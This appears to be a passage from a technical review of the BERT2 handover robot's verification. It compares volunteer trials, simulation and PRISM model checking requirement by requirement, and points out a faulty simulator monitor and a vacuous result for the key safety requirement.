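The first two premises are reasons to assign each requirement to the method that handles it best. The third is a reason to corroborate, that is, to check the same requirement with several methods, because a method is unlikely to reveal an error in its own model.

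Requirements 2 to 8 are a useful test of the argument. The team checked them with the revised models but did not resolve the disagreements, which they say they could have done with more time.

### What each method found

The fractions in this table leave out runs in which the requirement never came up or the recording failed. The PRISM figures are probabilities.

| Requirement | Volunteers | Tuned simulator | PRISM |
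|---|---|---|---|
| 2. No handover if the person is not ready | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 1.0 |
| 3. Handover if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.880 |
| 4. Decision within a set time | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | Formalised, no result reported |
| 5. Time out, release or decide not to release | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| 6. Hand does not close when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
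| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Hand below 250 mm per second within 10 cm | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not modelled |

BERT2 clearly fails requirement 7, because it sometimes moved too fast when it reset. This happened in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, and Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit to the reset. (Their text gives 78 violations in the trials, but their table lists 78 passes, which fits better with their remark that the fault was occasional.) Either the simulations or the trials alone would have found this fault.

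No method covered every requirement. The volunteers were always ready, so the trials never tested requirement 2. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so the simulator never tested requirement 8. The PRISM model has no distances or speeds, so it could not be used to check requirements 6 to 8.

These gaps come partly from the team's choices, though. The researchers could have asked volunteers to look away, or changed how the simulated person reached for the leg. Webster and colleagues say they could in principle add distances and speeds to the PRISM model, but warn that this can make model checking intractable. The final BERT2 model was far from that point, with 15,623 states, about an eighth as many as Dixon's Care-O-bot model. The table is therefore good evidence that each of these three set-ups was incomplete, but weaker evidence that any single method must be incomplete.

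The trials are the only evidence for requirement 8. They rely on the robot's own sensors to measure distances and speeds, and Webster and colleagues advise using independent sensors in real-world work.

Model checking revealed no new fault in any of these requirements. The result of 0.998 for requirement 5 only reflects the 0.2% crash rate the team had put into the model. They confirmed this by adding "or the software crashes" to the formula, which raised the result to 1. The formula for requirement 4 only requires the robot to try to release the leg within 2 seconds of the moment when all three readings are good. A robot that never reached a decision after a bad reading would still satisfy it.

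Webster and colleagues credit the combination of simulation and formal verification with exposing violations of requirements 4 to 6, but their tables show violations of only requirements 4 and 5. Both came from the crash, which simulation had revealed without PRISM.

The trials showed how often the sensors miss a person who is ready. The early simulations had no such errors, and the original PRISM model included them only at a guessed rate, where they had almost no effect on its result. BERT2 therefore needed both simulation and trials, but the case for model checking as a third method is weaker. An exhaustive search is most valuable when a program can make many decisions in many orders, and the handover program makes very few. Model checking did help indirectly, since Dixon reports that the team used the formal model to develop tests for the simulator.

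### Requirement 3: three ways of counting

The results for requirement 3 were 90% in the trials, 100% in simulation and 88% from PRISM. Most of the difference comes from what each method counted.

The trials left out the two handovers in which the robot dropped the leg, but counted the ten sensor errors as failures. The simulator's monitor started from the sensor readings instead of the person's actual state, so it left out every run with a sensor error. PRISM counted drops, sensor errors and crashes as failures. Its result equals the overall success rate (E5) because the person in the model is always ready.

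The published counts are detailed enough to put all three on the same footing. If sensor errors count as failures, and drops and crashes are left out, the success rates are:

- Trials: 88 of 98, or 89.8%.
- Simulator: 439 of 491, or 89.4%.
- PRISM, before the team added drops and the crash: 90.0%.

This agreement is no more independent than the agreement on the success rate, but it shows that the methods differed over the meaning of the requirement and hardly at all over the robot. Someone who had run only the simulator would have seen 446 passes out of 446 and had no reason to check the monitor.

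The simulator's total is odd in another way, because requirement 3 passed in 446 runs but only 439 handovers succeeded. In the other seven, the leg apparently fell, the sensors reported readiness anyway, and the robot then opened its hand. The monitor counted these runs as passes because it checked only for good sensor readings followed by a release.

### Requirement 2: a blind spot in all three methods

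Requirement 2 is the main safety requirement of the handover. Neither the simulator nor PRISM tested the dangerous case, so their respective results of 53 passes out of 53 and 1.0 are not perfect corroboration.

In all 500 simulations, the person followed the protocol and was ready. The monitor counted a person as "not ready" whenever any sensor failed to report readiness, so almost all of the 53 cases it counted were sensor errors. The simulator also recorded 53 sensor errors, 32 in pressure and 21 in location, but only 52 runs failed because of sensing, so one run must have had both errors. The monitor's other case seems to be a run in which the robot had dropped the leg.

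The 53 cases show that the control code keeps hold of the leg when the sensors wrongly report that the person is not ready. That is useful to know, but the dangerous error is the opposite one, when the sensors wrongly report that the person is ready.

The PRISM formula is a better translation of the requirement, because it refers to the person's actual gaze, pressure and hand location. In words:

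*It is always the case that if the person's gaze, pressure and location are not all correct, the robot has not tried to hand over the object.*

The trouble is that Webster and colleagues assume the modelled person is always ready, so the "if" part of the formula is never true and the formula holds whatever the robot does. Logicians call such a result vacuous. The team had also set the rate of false positives to zero, so the modelled sensors could not have registered an unready person as ready.

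Webster and colleagues publicly released their PRISM code in 2018, so anyone with the tool can check for this by computing the probability that the person is ever unready. If that probability is zero, the 1.0 for requirement 2 is vacuous.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing case matters. Suppose that a person is looking at the leg and touching it but has not yet taken its weight. With the team's original guesses of 95% for a correct reading and 5% for a false one, and one reading per sensor, the robot would release the leg with probability

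0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045

or about once in 22 attempts. The true figure could be far lower or higher, because nobody measured the rate of false positives.

All three methods have this gap because the team studied only the "typical use case", and requirement 2 is about people outside it. Comparing the methods with one another cannot reveal the gap, because they all share it.

Comparing the methods did reveal part of the problem. Webster and colleagues noticed that the simulator had tested requirement 2 while the trials had not, and this led them to the faulty monitor. They also say the trials had a notable "coverage hole" here, but they report PRISM's result of 1.0 without a similar warning.

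The team already had most of what they needed to fill the gap. Earlier random tests by Araiza-Illan and colleagues had produced many simulated people who did not follow the protocol. A monitor could have compared the simulated person's real position with the robot's decision to release. With volunteers, the team could have put a mat on the floor and asked people to touch the leg without pulling.

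### Extra work, and what to do when the methods still disagree

The verification needed little computing time. The 500 simulations would take less than ten hours on one computer. PRISM took about as long as a single simulation to build its final model, and less than a minute to check any one requirement. The engineers' work is the larger burden, since they have to write the formal model, build the simulated sensors, translate every requirement twice and then work out why the results differ. Webster and colleagues do not report how many hours this took.

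Dixon and her co-authors accept that the extra modelling is an evident limitation, but argue that the approach also saves effort, because less demanding abstract methods come first and show where more demanding ones are needed. For example, the simulator's suspicious drop rate prompted the 100 trials of the grip before any volunteers arrived. That is a fair example, but the trials with volunteers went ahead at full size anyway and would have revealed the drops too. It is unclear whether the approach saves work overall.

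Sometimes the methods still give different results when time or money runs out. In that case, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only the lowest figure. If three methods give reliabilities of 92%, 98% and 93% for a system, all three support the claim that it is at least 92% reliable.

Using the lowest figure is sensible as long as at least one method includes each important kind of failure. The early BERT2 simulations, for example, included drops but no sensor errors. If the team had corrected the drop rate to 3% before the trials, the simulator would have given about 97% and PRISM almost 100%. The lowest figure would then have been above the 95% target, which the robot probably misses. For requirement 2, the rule gives a perfect score to something nobody tested. The 92% in the example would also need a margin of error, because it is still an estimate.

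### Dixon's view in 2020

Dixon returned to the BERT2 work in her invited talk at a 2020 symposium on temporal reasoning. Her slides advocate "a suite of verification and validation techniques" and give the dropped legs and the sensor errors as examples of what the comparison revealed. But much of her case is for dividing the work among methods. She says that different types of verification may suit different components, and that formal verification may not be the best technique for checking speed or closeness. The results for requirements 6 to 8 support her view.

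One approach in the talk makes this division more precise by giving each component of a robot an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. Engineers verify each component with whatever technique suits it. For example, they might use software testing for a vision system whose inner workings are hidden, and formal proof for the component that chooses between plans. Each component's guarantee then has to support the next component's assumption.

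Applying this to BERT2 would have exposed the gap in requirement 2. The control program guarantees that it releases the leg only after three good readings. The requirement follows only if the sensors also guarantee that three good readings mean the person is ready. The 53 simulated cases support the first guarantee, but nothing in the study supports the second.

Dixon also describes a user study from the University of Hertfordshire that addressed questions outside the BERT2 requirements. Forty people worked with a home robot that either appeared faulty or did not. The errors seemed to lower people's opinion of the robot's reliability but not to affect whether they followed its instructions, a result that a model checker could hardly have predicted. Dixon lists both too much and too little trust in robots among the open challenges, along with uncertain and unstructured environments and systems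 that learn.

### Later work on combining methods

Later publications mostly accept the argument against relying on one method. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the shared view of a working group of robotics researchers and engineers that exhaustive testing is impossible in varied environments and that designers cannot model what they have not anticipated. It also explains why trials alone cannot establish very low accident rates. Engineers would have to operate an unverified vehicle for a very long time to confirm fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, so they have to work out what the sensors, actuators and control system must each achieve. Michael Fisher of the BERT2 team co-wrote the paper, so it partly restates the team's own view.

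Some separate evidence comes from a robot arm for capturing space debris. The arm is a case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2024 workshop that Dixon and Fisher took part in. The arm's developers used proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed, and the physical tests revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

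BERT2 is another of the workshop's 11 case studies. Farrell and colleagues identify its open problem as scaling corroborative V&V beyond narrowly defined collaborative tasks. More generally, they say that combining results from different techniques is an unsolved problem, and ask whether engineers can be sure that the techniques verify the same property. In the BERT2 study, engineers could not be sure of this for requirements 2 and 3.

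Recent work at Manchester deals with parts of this problem. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into structured English that software can convert into temporal logic. They drew the requirements from a hazard analysis that included human error, which is a better starting point for safety than a typical user. Dixon is not an author of the paper, but it cites the BERT2 study as related work.

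Several of the original requirements were as vague as BERT2's "set time". The researchers had to ask an expert on the dressing robot what "timely" meant, and it became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 ticks of the system's clock in another. Under another requirement, when a collision between robot and user is possible, the robot must detect it with a probability of at least 0.9. This avoids the mistake in BERT2's monitor because the possible collision and its detection are separate variables, so a sensor error cannot change whether a collision counts as possible. The translation took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert, which gives some idea of the effort that Webster and colleagues did not report.

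Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe software that automatically regenerates an assurance case whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The researchers plan to cover a system's whole life, but so far they have applied their framework only to the design stage, with PRISM and another formal method. It would have saved the BERT2 team some bookkeeping as E1 turned into E5, but it would not have revealed that the sensor model was wrong or that requirement 2 might hold vacuously.

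The Liverpool researchers could write the PRISM model by hand because BERT2 follows a short set of explicit rules. Learning systems pose a more basic difficulty, because a neural network that had learned the handover from examples would have no such rules to copy. Farrell and colleagues note that researchers have made progress in verifying neural networks in isolation, but that using those results to guarantee the behaviour of a whole system is still an open problem. Until somebody solves it, engineers checking such a robot will have to rely mainly on simulation and trials, which test only a sample of the situations it could face.
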